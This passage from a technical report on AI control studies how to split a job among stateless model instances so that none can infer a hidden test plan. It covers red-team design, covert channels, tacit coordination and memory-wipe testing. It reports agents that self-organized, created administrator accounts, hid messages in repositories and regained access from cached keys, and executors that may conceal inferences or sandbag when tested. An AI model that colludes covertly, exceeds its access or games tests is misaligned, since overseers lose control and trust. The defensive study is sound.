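A few skilled campaigns can still provide strong evidence if they would usually find a leak that exists. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% against a safe one. One failure then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine (0.9/0.1), and two independent failures divide them by 81. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both, its failure would not change those odds.

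Testers can estimate the first rate with a positive control, a split with a deliberate leak. The leak should be about as hard to exploit as the ones they are worried about, since a red team that finds an obvious leak may still miss a subtle one.

One practical compromise is to let the red team learn freely until it has found its best attack, then freeze that attack and run it 300 times with fresh instances and jobs. The frozen runs can be independent, so the 3/*n* bound applies to them. The bound does not cover an attack the team failed to find, or one an executor might develop by learning across runs.

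## How much of a plan can be inferred from its fragments

An executor can learn part of a plan without breaking any rule, by reading its own subtasks and filling in what is missing. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes two ways this can happen. In inference, an adversary deduces a fact it never saw from a single response. In composition, the adversary must combine two or more responses to deduce the fact, and controls that check one step at a time do the least to prevent this. An executor with three subtasks can draw inferences from each one separately and from several together.

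### What a capable reader fills in

Models often meet requirements that nobody has given them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) counted an unstated requirement as guessed if a model satisfied it at least 98% of the time. By that standard, models guessed 41.1% of unstated requirements on average, and stronger models guessed more. Many of the guessed requirements were conventions, such as opening with a summary or avoiding special characters. A model can follow these out of habit without inferring what the developer wanted, so the figures don't measure insight into a plan. They do suggest that a model can guess parts of a conventional plan before the job starts, and that designers should prefer to hide facts that can't be guessed from convention.

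Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tried to reconstruct users' whole requests from the websites a research agent visited. Their attacker, like an internet provider, sees which sites the agent visits, when, and how much data passes, but not the pages, the searches or the request. The agents visited roughly 70 to 140 sites per request. The attacker, a language model, read five examples of site lists paired with the requests behind them, then guessed the request behind a new list.

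Another model scored each guess from 0 to 1. On 20 test requests, the guesses averaged 0.77 for the user's goal (such as comparing or planning) and about 0.74 for the type of source involved, but only 0.52 for the specific subjects. Goal scores were lower, at 0.54 and 0.57, for agents that left sparser traces. The attack still worked when the researchers hid 40% of the trace, and their defenses reduced its effectiveness by 29% on average.

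A vague guess would earn some credit, so a score of 0.77 doesn't mean that the attacker recovered 77% of the requests. The attacker also watched the whole session, which makes it more like a reader with the pooled fragments than a single instance. Still, it inferred the purpose of these tasks more readily than their details. An operator would probably fail to hide that a job prepares a test, but would have a better chance of hiding which of eight grading rules applies.

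### An attacker with the right questions

How fragments combine is easier to study when each fragment is exact. Patil and colleagues give each agent a table that is harmless by itself. In one scenario, the attacker wants to know who flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. It has a table linking employee numbers to flights, and three other agents hold the payment methods, the names and departments, and the travel approvals. The attacker questions them in turn and identifies Jane Smith in marketing, the company voucher she used and the manager who approved her trip.

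The researchers built 119 scenarios, balanced between sensitive targets like this one and harmless targets that also required combining tables. The attacker was always Qwen3-32B, an open model, and the defending agents ran on Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. In the baseline, each defender knew only its own table and reasoned step by step about a question.

The researchers then tried two stronger defenses. In the theory-of-mind defense, a defender reviews the attacker's questions so far and estimates what the attacker is trying to work out. In the collaborative defense, the defenders pool their records of those questions and vote, with a single vote enough to block.

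| Defender | Defense | Sensitive targets protected | Harmless targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Plain reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Collaborative | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain reasoning | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Collaborative | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Plain reasoning | 70.5% | 63.6% |
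| GPT-5 | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Collaborative | 88.0% | 66.3% |

With plain reasoning, Qwen3-32B protected 31.1% of the sensitive targets. The attacker reached the other 68.9%, the same rate at which it reached the harmless targets. The two rates also match for Gemini. These defenders apparently did not distinguish sensitive questions from harmless ones, and the attacker probably would have failed in the "protected" cases anyway. Telling Gemini which combinations were sensitive and showing it the earlier questions raised its protection rate to only 39.1%, but the same help raised GPT-5's from 70.5% to 92.1%.

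The theory-of-mind defense protected slightly more sensitive targets than the collaborative defense on all three models, but it lowered Qwen's and Gemini's success on harmless requests by 12 to 13 points. The collaborative defense didn't reduce harmless success on any model. Sharing records may not explain all of its advantage, because a single Qwen defender that voted several times by itself protected 97.1% of the sensitive targets, although its success on harmless ones fell to 57.4%. The best arrangement, Gemini with the collaborative defense, handled both halves of a matched pair correctly only 61.8% of the time.

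A split job can't use these defenses unchanged, because they involve giving the defenders a list of which facts are dangerous in combination. The executor is the adversary, and giving it that list would reveal much of what the split is meant to hide. A trusted orchestrator could apply the same idea by recording which revealing pieces each instance has received and giving the last piece to a different instance.

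This is close to a worst case because the attacker starts with a correct plan, so it knows which fact to look for, whom to ask and in what order. An executor that only receives subtasks is at a much greater disadvantage because it may not know which fact is hidden, and it can't request a missing piece or question the other instances.

An executor could still reconstruct a split job more often than these rates suggest. The attacker failed on about a third of the harmless targets, where nobody had a reason to resist, so a stronger model might have done better against the same defenders. The secrets were also arbitrary. General knowledge could not reveal who flew to Honolulu, whereas a plan for testing a model resembles many documents the executor has already read.

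### When every agent leaks nothing

A designer might hope to limit the leak from each agent separately and conclude that the whole job is safe. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri examined this hope for a chain of *n* agents. Agent *i* receives the previous agent's output, some ordinary task material and a secret Sᵢ of its own, and passes on an output Oᵢ. Suppose each output reveals at most εᵢ bits about that agent's own secret. If the secrets are independent, their theorem limits what the final output reveals about all the secrets together:

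I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²ε₂ + … + εₙ

If every agent has the same limit ε, the upper bound on total leakage is (2ⁿ − 1)ε for n agents, or 31ε for five. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri interpret this to mean that leakage grows exponentially along the chain and that the earliest agents matter most. But the theorem gives only an upper bound, so the actual leakage may be small even when the bound is large.

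The same assumptions in fact give a much lower ceiling. For two agents, the total leak splits into two parts:

I(O₂; S₁, S₂) = I(O₂; S₂) + I(O₂; S₁ | S₂)

The first part is what the second agent leaks about its own secret, which is at most ε₂. The second part is what the final output reveals about S₁ to someone who already knows S₂. This is at most ε₁, because the second agent learned about S₁ only through the first agent's output. The total is at most ε₁ + ε₂, which is lower than the theorem's bound of 2ε₁ + ε₂. Repeating this step along a longer chain limits the total leak to the sum of the agents' limits, so five agents that each have a limit of ε leak at most 5ε in total.

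Even the plain sum is safe only if each agent learns about earlier work solely through the previous agent's output. Real jobs rarely work that way, because agents also share files. Suppose one agent in the twelve-piece example knows whether presentation counts and records the answer as a letter. A coin toss has decided which of two keys the job uses, and a later agent has that key so that it can write a plain summary.

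| Does presentation count? | Key in use | First agent writes | Later agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | A | "Counts" |
| Yes | 2 | B | "Counts" |
| No | 1 | B | "Does not count" |
| No | 2 | A | "Does not count" |

Someone who sees only the letter A still finds "yes" and "no" equally likely, and so does someone who sees only the key. The later agent has no secret to leak. Each separate limit is therefore zero, and so is their sum, but the final summary reveals the full bit because the key reached the later agent by a route the theorem doesn't cover.

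Testing each subtask alone can show that a split is bad, but confirming that it is good also requires examining the pieces together, including any reference material that several instances can open.

The measurements by Asif and Mohammadi Amiri provide only indirect evidence about whole pipelines. Their leakage estimate for medical questions rose as the chain grew longer, but it averages each agent's leak about its own secret and doesn't measure the total. Their attack results in the same setting are easier to interpret. Attackers failed to infer the secret 42% of the time with two agents and 21% with five, even though the fourth agent's role was to filter out sensitive material and the fifth's was to check compliance.

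Retraining the agents to leak less raised the attackers' failure rate from 21% to 70% in the five-agent chain, but lowered success on ordinary questions from 87% to 81%. An operator who split the job because retraining was impractical can't do this. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might filter better or infer more.

### Recognizing a test

Researchers have studied one kind of situational inference in detail, whether a model can tell that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts to 12 models, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five closed questions about where a transcript came from, choosing the questions that worked best for that model.

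The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and in each commercial family the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that larger models are better at detecting tests. A split that passes with one executor may therefore need retesting when the operator upgrades the model.

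Part of this skill may be sensitivity to style. In a separate comparison by Li and colleagues, which model had written a real-use transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. The researchers asked models about testing directly, so they treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice spontaneously.

Models mention that they might be in a test much less often when nobody asks. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous robot-control tasks. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the model appeared to suspect a test in 19% of those with a single exchange and 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step with feedback. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the rates may not apply to others. Training can also change the rate. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went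 from mentioning tests 20% of the time to 80% over the course of its training.

A model may detect a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations in all six open models they examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 prompts from an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal was a poor predictor of which answers would mention a test. Testers who only search transcripts for such remarks will probably miss most of what the executor has detected.

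These studies show that models can recognize a task's purpose from unintended cues, but not that they can reconstruct a plan. Whether something is a test is a single yes-or-no question, and models have probably seen many published benchmarks in training. Knowing that a task is a test may also be of little use. OpenAI's agents knew which benchmark they were taking and had read its paper, but were still wrong about how the grader worked. In the twelve-piece example, the subtasks are openly about a test, so a model that recognizes this learns nothing about the grading rule.

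Test recognition may matter more for the red-team exercise, because an executor that suspects a test may conceal what it has inferred. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has checked whether models answer honestly when asked if a transcript is a test. Asking an executor to name the hidden plan also depends on it answering honestly, so testers should also ask other capable models and people to name the plan.

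### Stripping a subtask one clue at a time

Testers can find which parts of a subtask reveal the plan by removing them one at a time. They first give two groups of fresh instances the subtask exactly as an instance would receive it, including attached files and folder listings. One group does the subtask, while each instance in the other group reads the same material with the list of eight grading rules and names one rule. The groups are separate so that being asked about the rules doesn't influence the work.

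The testers then prepare four altered versions, each with one type of clue removed. In the first, they replace the names of people, products and projects with neutral labels. They have to do this in the attachments too, because a name left in an attached file could reveal what a label stands for. A similar leak occurs in *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026), where a model reconstructs a user's question from search queries in which tags such as "person" or "organization" replace the names. The model can often work out what the tags stand for because the search results remain readable.

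The second version replaces file and folder names with random ones. The third removes signs of order, such as step numbers, dates and references to earlier or later work. The fourth deletes any explanation of what the result is for. Testers also need a version without any of these clues, since two clues may reveal the same fact and removing only one would not hide it. Assigning subtasks at random is a separate protection and needs its own test.

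Suppose the subtask is to write the template for the final summary. The template itself shows whether wrong answers lose points, which leaves four possible rules. A folder name and a sentence about the summary's purpose both show whether partly correct answers earn credit, which leaves two. The results might look like these invented figures:

| Version of the subtask | Names the right rule | Acceptable work |
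|---|---|---|
| As written | 50% | 95% |
| No names | 50% | 94% |
| No file paths | 50% | 95% |
| No ordering | 50% | 95% |
| No purpose | 50% | 82% |
| None of the four | 25% | 80% |
| No file paths, purpose reworded | 25% | 94% |

Removing any single type of clue has no effect, so testers who tried only this would wrongly conclude that the wording was harmless. Removing all four types cuts the success rate in half but ruins about one in six otherwise acceptable templates. The last version, which still tells the executor who will read the summary but doesn't mention partial credit, works best.

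The remaining 25% comes from the work itself, because the template has a line for deductions only if wrong answers lose points. The orchestrator could ask for that line under every rule and delete it later if it isn't needed. The success rate should then fall to 12.5%, the same as guessing.

Quality should be measured separately because missing information can lower it substantially. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that models performed 22.6% worse on average when a prompt left out a requirement. The drop is presumably smallest for requirements that models can guess. If an executor works just as well without a detail, then, the detail may have been irrelevant, or the executor may have inferred it. The guessing group helps to distinguish these cases. The distinction matters because removing an irrelevant project name may hide something without lowering quality, whereas removing a detail that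 the executor can infer hides little, even though quality barely drops.

Stripping names, history and purpose from a subtask may also make the executor more suspicious, because a short request without them can look more like a benchmark question than real work. Testers can check for this by asking a third group whether the subtask seems to come from an evaluation.

About 100 guesses per version are enough to distinguish 50% accuracy from 25%. Detecting a drop from 25% to 20% would take about 1,100 per version, although these trials take little compute because the instance only has to read and answer.

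After repeating the procedure for all twelve subtasks, the testers give the stripped versions to the pooled reader. The reader will still learn from the letter codes and their legend whether presentation counts, unless the stripping has broken the link between the two.

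## Choosing what the red team may know and do when humans play a stateless agent

Testers may want people to play the executor, because people can agree to try their hardest and to report honestly what they worked out, whereas a model may do neither. But the executor is stateless, so it keeps no memory from one run to the next, while people remember earlier runs. Testers therefore have to decide what the players may know, keep and do. Each of these permissions is an affordance, and a split that passes with one set of affordances can fail with another.

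### What each affordance does to the result

Players who know how the scaffold works, including which files the instances share and how the orchestrator hands out subtasks, can start looking for the plan immediately. If testers withhold this knowledge, the players may fail only because they spent their time learning how the scaffold works. An operator could infer little from such a failure about an executor that has read the scaffold's public documentation.

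A strategy agreed beforehand matters most when the instances can exchange very little. Suppose one instance in the twelve-piece example has three of the four revealing pieces, so two rules remain possible. Another instance has the fourth piece but can send only one yes-or-no signal. If the players have agreed what the signal means, the receiver names the rule every time. Without that agreement, the receiver has to guess the meaning and is right half the time, the same as with no signal. Withholding a strategy from the players can therefore make a working channel look harmless.

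A human player who remembers earlier turns can combine subtasks from instances that the scaffold keeps apart. In the example, the best possible success rate was 20% for one instance and 33% for two that pool their subtasks. A person who plays two instances and remembers both can reach 33% even with no channel between the instances, and the testers may then wrongly conclude that the isolation failed.

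Notes have a similar effect, but testers can match them to the deployment more easily. Players should be able to write wherever an instance can write, and nowhere else. For example, they should be allowed to leave comments in shared files, since the executor can, but not to keep a private notebook, since it has none.

Too little time makes players fail for reasons unrelated to the split. Extra attempts help players mainly when they also get feedback. If the company keeps one grading rule for a series of jobs and tells players after each job whether their answer was right, they can eliminate one of the eight possible rules with each wrong answer. Someone who learned nothing from the subtasks would then find the rule within four jobs half the time, and within eight jobs every time. Without feedback, the same person would be right on one job in eight on average.

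Help from models makes up for some of what the players don't know. Without it, players may miss the plan because they are unfamiliar with test formats, and testers may wrongly conclude that the split hid it. But an assistant that keeps its chat history also gives players a shared memory, so every turn needs a fresh session.

The last affordance to settle is whether red-teamers can recognize other instances, that is, know that a file or message came from a teammate. People who know this will probably search the file for clues, while others may skim it. Models react less predictably. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a 20-round game in which each player gets ten points a round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. They told some models that the opponent was another AI agent, and others that it was the same model as them.

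When told to maximize their own payoff, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed about three points more on average if they believed they were facing themselves. When told to put collective welfare first, they contributed less if they believed this. In a second study with reworded prompts, almost all the differences fell below one point. Testers can't assume that instances will help each other more once they recognize each other, so they should run the test with and without that recognition.

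### How people differ from copies of a model

People have some advantages over the executor: they remember earlier turns, they can talk in the corridor or after work, and they may know the staff who wrote the plan. Testers can check whether players have talked by running a marker test on them, with a reward for anyone who can state another player's string. If someone can, the players were not separate, and the results are not evidence about separate instances.

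The executor has advantages that are harder to give to people. It can read a long file in seconds, it has some knowledge of almost every field, and many near-identical copies of it can run. A copy may also be able to predict what the others will do by working out what it would do itself.

Game theorists call an option that stands out to everyone a focal point. Two people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place may both go to the main station, for instance. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions of this kind and compared them with earlier answers from about 50 people. They measured agreement with a coordination index:

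CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of players, and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. The index is the probability that two players picked at random made the same choice. Suppose ten players each choose one of five shared files to search for a message. Six choose the same file, and the other four each choose a different one of the remaining files. The index is (6 × 5)/(10 × 9), or about 33%, compared with 20% for random choices.

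For the yes-or-no signal, the index is also the receiver's success rate, because the receiver is right only if both players chose the same meaning. Copies that choose the same meaning 90% of the time get most of the benefit of a planning meeting without holding one.

The models coordinated about as well as people on one set of questions, but people did clearly better on the other because they drew on cultural cues that the models missed. Groups of models from the same family agreed substantially more than mixed groups. More room to reason did not help the models and sometimes made them worse, often because they chose something arbitrary, such as the first option on a shuffled list. These results suggest that copies coordinate well mainly because they are alike, and less because they reason skillfully about each other.

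Researchers disagree about how similar models' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended request from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average, so even unrelated models often converge. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, and that answers to the same question will always look alike by that standard. They found that some similarity remained after allowing for this, and that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. The instances in a split job have different subtasks, so one copy may predict another less accurately than studies with identical prompts suggest.

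### What models without shared memory can do

Around the start of 2025, Griffin's *Subversion Strategy Evaluation* reported that models without shared memory were poor at keeping to a common strategy but did better with planning documents. Results from 2026 are stronger but uneven, even leaving aside OpenAI's agents, which organized themselves that July without being told to.

Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, asked one model instance to describe two words so that a separate instance could tell which was the target. A third model looked for obvious signals, and any trial it flagged counted as a failure. A pair of words counted as a success only if the receiver was right with each word as the target, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 92% of 300 pairs, while the other six models ranged from 5% to 64%. Instances of the same model coordinated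 better than instances of different models.

The experiment shows that at least one recent model can coordinate with a copy of itself without agreeing on a method first, which human strangers may find harder. It doesn't show that models would evade a careful monitor, because both instances knew they were playing a game and the third model was a small one told to flag only what a casual reader would notice.

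In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic tasks to groups of four agents without telling them that anyone else was present. Two of the four each held half of a calculation and needed the other's result. The prompts described a shared store as part of each agent's own workspace, for saving intermediate results.

A second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol. When the two agents shared a store, both got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When each had a private store, they never both did. The agents used each other's results even though their prompts didn't disclose that the store was shared, so agents don't need to recognize other instances for information to pass between them.

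When the prompt asked GPT-6 Astra's agents to check their workspace again before submitting, they read each other's entries in all 50 runs. Without that clause, they did so in one run out of 50, because they looked at the store once at the start and never went back. Human players should therefore get the executor's prompts word for word, since a summary could leave out a clause like this.

These tasks were also unusually easy to join, because each agent knew exactly which value it lacked and its partner usually saved that value under the same name. An executor in the twelve-piece example would not know what it was missing.

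### Why players can't forget on request

Designers have long used people to simulate machines. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person produces the responses while the user believes a machine does. This lets designers study a product before anyone can build it, but the results are misleading if the hidden person understands more than the machine would.

One remedy is to build the machine's limits into the equipment. In the early 1980s, John Gould and colleagues at IBM had people dictate letters to a "listening typewriter" that was really a typist in another room. They simulated a machine with a small vocabulary by having a computer screen out words that weren't on a list, so the typist didn't have to pretend not to understand them.

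*Clever Hands* (2003) gives good reason to doubt that testers could replace such equipment by asking players to ignore what they saw in an earlier turn. In it, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. Some were very easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides. Random answers should be right about half the time, but the students were right 54% of the time on the hard questions and 82% on the easy ones.

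Better instructions helped only partly. Another 16 people still got 64% of the easy questions right after hearing a fuller explanation of randomness and discussing it for five minutes. In a second experiment, a $50 prize for the most random answers made no significant difference. The students who could win it believed they had answered 52% of all the questions correctly, but the actual figure was 64%.

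In *Can we ignore our own knowledge?*, Dunham and Mansfield repeated the first experiment and left out students who had misunderstood the instructions. The rest got 82.5% of the easy questions right and 46.8% of the hard ones. Most students in the easy group got nearly everything right, but the scores fell into two clusters, so some people may be able to set their knowledge aside, though testers would have trouble identifying them in advance.

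The effect could be large enough to spoil a test of the grading rule. Suppose a player learns the rule while playing one instance, then tries to guess at random while playing another. If the player were right 82% of the time on each of the three yes-or-no choices, they would name the whole rule 55% of the time (0.82³), against 12.5% for someone who didn't know it. Even at 64% for each choice, they would name it 26% of the time. This calculation treats the choices as independent, and playing a role differs from answering trivia at random. A player might also overcorrect and avoid the right answer. In either case, testers couldn't tell how much of the score came from the subtasks.

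Asking players how they reached their answers doesn't solve the problem. In a third experiment, Wegner and colleagues asked 19 students to sense a partner's answers through slight finger movements. The partner worked for the researchers and heard no questions. The students still answered 87% of the easy questions correctly, and on average credited the partner with 36% of the influence on their answers. A red-team player could similarly believe they had inferred the rule from a template when they had really remembered it.

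### Working from notes in ten-minute turns

If players can't forget, testers can replace them between turns. The research organization Ought tried something close to this in 2018 to see whether people could solve hard problems by each contributing briefly. Each participant in its relay experiments worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then left their notes and code for the next person. 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, and they solved four.

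One person would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes to solve each puzzle. The relays averaged about 70 minutes per puzzle, so they often had enough time in total, but many participants had to spend much of their turn reading what others had left. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on a program without finding an error in a single line.

Ought treated the experiments as exploratory, and the results don't prove that splitting the work caused the failures. Participants' skill varied widely, and some could not have solved the puzzles alone. A red team has the same problem, so testers should choose pooled readers with about the same skill as the players.

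Participants also took several attempts to learn to spend part of their turn preparing for the next person. Ought responded by replacing strangers with lasting teams that could develop a shared strategy. In separate experiments on reading comprehension, people had 90 seconds for each fragment of a question. Questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours. Ought concluded that the time limit was making people frantic, and that limiting how much each person could read and write, perhaps to 400 characters, might work better.

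A red team can use the same approach by passing only what the scaffold passes between turns and giving the players plenty of time. A ten-minute limit would mainly handicap slow readers, and the executor reads quickly. Even with more time, human strangers will probably do worse than copies of a model at picking up each other's work, since OpenAI's agents often seemed to understand cryptic notes immediately.

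However, the relay participants had one advantage over the executor, because each could see the original puzzle and knew what a solution would look like.

### One player, new players or a separated team

Having one person play every instance requires the fewest people. In the twelve-piece example, that person has seen all twelve subtasks by the end of the fourth turn and is effectively a pooled reader. Only the first turn shows what an isolated instance can infer. This design is useful for trying out attacks and estimating the maximum that reassembly could recover, but it can't test isolation.

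Using a new person for each instance removes the memory problem. Each job takes four people, so 300 jobs would need 1,200 people if nobody played twice. The larger drawback is that strangers lack what copies of a model have in common. If they fail to use a channel, it may be because they could not guess each other's intentions.

Alternatively, four people can plan together and then go to separate rooms, where each plays one instance. The planning has to end before the orchestrator draws the grading rule and assigns the subtasks, or the players could share the facts that the split is meant to hide. Of the three designs, this one most closely resembles copies with the same training. It may let the players coordinate too well, because a team can agree on a more detailed scheme than copies would reach independently.

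Running both of the last two designs helps show how much depends on planning. If strangers name the rule in 20% of jobs and separated teams name it in 60%, the operator knows that the split has a usable channel and that the danger depends on how well copies can coordinate without meeting. If both groups name it in 60% of jobs, planning makes no difference, and the operator should assume that the executor can exploit the leak too.

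A team that plays again remembers the previous job. Drawing a new rule for each job makes the old answer useless, but the players still know which subtasks were revealing and what worked, so their campaign counts as one trial until they freeze the plan.

At that point, models can replace the human players. The team writes down its strategy, and the testers give it to fresh instances of the executor's model, which, unlike the humans, really are copies that start without memories. This makes hundreds of independent runs practical. The models may refuse to follow the plan or deliberately follow it badly, so the testers should also try the same plan on an openly harmless puzzle with the same structure. If the instances fail at the puzzle too, their failure on the real split is weak evidence that it is safe.

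Human and model red teams can't replace each other. Testers can count on people, but not on a model, to try hard and report honestly. However, people can't imitate the statelessness, speed and similarity of models.

### A rule for granting affordances

Testers need a consistent rule for which affordances to give the red team, because an operator who wants a split to pass can always find a reason to withhold one more. A sensible rule is to grant every affordance the deployed model might have, except those that a separately tested mechanism blocks.

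Memory is the simplest case. The testers can bring in new players for each turn if they have shown that the scaffold wipes an instance's memory. If they have only read this in the documentation, they should keep the same players, who will remember the earlier turns.

A tested memory wipe may still fail sometimes, and the final claim has to include that possibility. If the wipe fails in at most 1% of runs, and players without memories succeed at most 24% of the time, the overall success rate is at most 25%, even if every failed wipe leads to reassembly. If the 1% and 24% limits each hold with 95% confidence, the 25% limit holds with at least 90% confidence.

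Whether to let the players agree on a strategy beforehand is harder to judge. The rule favors allowing it, because copies of a model share their training and nothing in the scaffold stops them from choosing the same approach. They may even have learned common habits from training alongside other agents. But the deployed instances will never meet to plan, and operators can fairly object that a human team's plan is unrealistically good, so testers should also report the result without an agreed strategy.

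Players should get feedback between jobs unless the company can show that it keeps transcripts of these jobs out of training. A stateless executor can't remember whether its last attempt succeeded. But if the company later trains the model on the transcripts and rewards the successful ones, the lessons can reach future instances through the model's weights, even if their contexts are wiped.

The operator may also argue that the orchestrator's code is secret and should be kept from the players. That argument holds only if testers have checked that no instance can open the code and that the company hasn't published it or used it in training. Telling instances not to communicate never justifies withholding a channel from the players, because a hostile executor can ignore the instruction.

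The rule doesn't cover conversations in the corridor, since the deployed model can't have them. Testers can forbid these conversations without testing any mechanism in the scaffold, but they need to make sure the players comply.

The rule is hard to apply to abilities that no tester can give people, such as reading at a model's speed or being copies of each other. Extra time, a planning meeting and help from a model are substitutes, but nobody has established how closely they match those abilities. A new version of the executor could also make them inadequate.

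If a split fails because a generous rule let the red team know or do something, the operator can build a mechanism that removes that knowledge or ability, and then test it. This improves both the deployment and the result.

### Three levels for the twelve-piece example

The company could run its test at three levels. The low level shows whether an executor might discover the grading rule by accident during ordinary work. The middle level applies the rule for a deployment whose memory wipe has passed its own test. The company should base its decision on the middle level's result. The high level assumes that the wipe has failed and that the executor has studied the scaffold closely. If the split fails only at the high level, the company's secrecy depends on protections such as the wipe.

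At every level, the orchestrator draws a new rule for each scored job, and players submit one answer per job. They never learn the rule or the assignment of subtasks in advance.

| Affordance | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the scaffold | The executor's prompts and the eight possible rules | Also the public documentation and the number of instances | Also the orchestrator's code and blank versions of all twelve subtasks |
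| Agreed strategy | None | A planning meeting and a written plan | The same, with revisions between jobs |
| Memory between turns | None, with a new person for each instance | The plan, but nothing from earlier turns or scored jobs | Everything from earlier jobs |
| Notes | Only the files that the subtasks require | Anywhere the scaffold lets an instance write | The same, plus a notebook that lasts between jobs |
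| Time | Enough to finish the subtasks | Enough to finish and search for clues | No limit |
| Attempts before scoring | None | Ten practice jobs for the planning team | As many practice jobs as the team wants |
| Feedback | None | After practice jobs only | After every job |
| Help from models | None | A fresh session with the executor's model each turn | A fresh session with the strongest available model each turn |
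| Recognition of other instances | Players don't know that others exist | Players know that teammates share the job | Players know which files came from teammates |

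## Testing ephemeral and wiped state

The company may deny its players any memory of earlier turns only if the scaffold wipes each instance's memory, so the wipe needs a separate test. A common method is to use an ephemeral environment, in which each instance starts on a new virtual machine with a blank context and the scaffold destroys both when the instance finishes. This does not undo any changes the instance made outside its machine.

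### What outlives a fresh machine

Destroying the machine removes its files, running programs and the text of the instance's conversation, but the services it connected to keep running as before. A surface is any place where an instance's actions can leave a trace, and it becomes a channel if another instance can read that trace.

| Surface | What can remain after the instance ends |
|---|---|
| Shared cache | Copies of files that instances fetched or made, kept so that the next request is faster |
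| Package store | Software packages, uploaded files and signs of who fetched what |
| Logs | Records of what the instance did, including text it chose |
| Task queue | Unfinished jobs, repeat attempts and error messages |
| Service account (a login for programs) | Saved settings, usage totals and access rights |
| Model provider's servers | Stored conversations, uploaded files and memory features |
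| Outputs | The finished work |

OpenAI's agents left traces on several of these. On 20 July 2026, while responding to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 repositories (separate sections of the package store) that agents had used for messages. A day earlier, agents running on a different internal model had found key material and code that previous agents had left in the store's cache, and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in. Fresh sandboxes couldn't have prevented this, because the material was stored outside the sandboxes.

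Testers can easily overlook the provider's servers, since an operator who rents a model usually can't inspect them. Testers should check that a "blank" context really is blank. Most Claude Code subagents, for example, load shared memory files at startup.

Outputs are an exception to wiping because the operator needs them. If one instance tidies the sheet of sample answers and another builds on it, the sheet has to be kept between the two runs.

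### Confinement and noninterference

Butler Lampson studied this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop the program from passing the data to its owner. The customer must prevent the program from keeping a memory, since it could save the data and hand it over later, but Lampson showed that this isn't enough. The program might still write to a file its owner can read, hide information in the bill for its services, or slow down a shared computer in a pattern that another program can detect. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel because nobody designed it to carry information.

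Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied an exact standard in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Under their definition of noninterference, what one user does must make no difference to what another can observe. For a split job, let *w* be everything that all the instances did, in order, and let *w* − A be the same sequence without the actions of instance A. Then A does not interfere with instance B if, for every possible *w*,

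view_B(*w*) = view_B(*w* − A)

where view_B is everything B can observe. In other words, B must see exactly what it would have seen if A had never run.

This is stricter than deleting files. Suppose A saves a file in a shared space and the scaffold deletes it before B starts. B can't read the file, but the space's usage total may still be higher than before, or a package that A fetched may load faster. B can infer from either difference that A did something. In the twelve-piece example, an instance that already holds three of the revealing pieces needs only one yes-or-no answer, so even a trace this small could be enough.

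Full noninterference is too strict for most split jobs, because instances have to use each other's work. The operator can instead list the permitted outputs and require that A affect B only through them. But this weaker rule doesn't limit what A puts into a permitted output.

The words "for every possible *w*" also mean that a test can find interference but can't prove that there is none. Because a model's behavior varies from run to run, testers need to compare many runs with and without A. They can toss a coin before each job to decide whether A does its subtask or stays idle, then ask a judge who sees only B's view to say which it was. If A doesn't interfere, the judge will be right half the time. If the judge's true accuracy is 60%, a test with 200 jobs has about a four-in-five chance of detecting the interference.

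### What SLSA requires of build services

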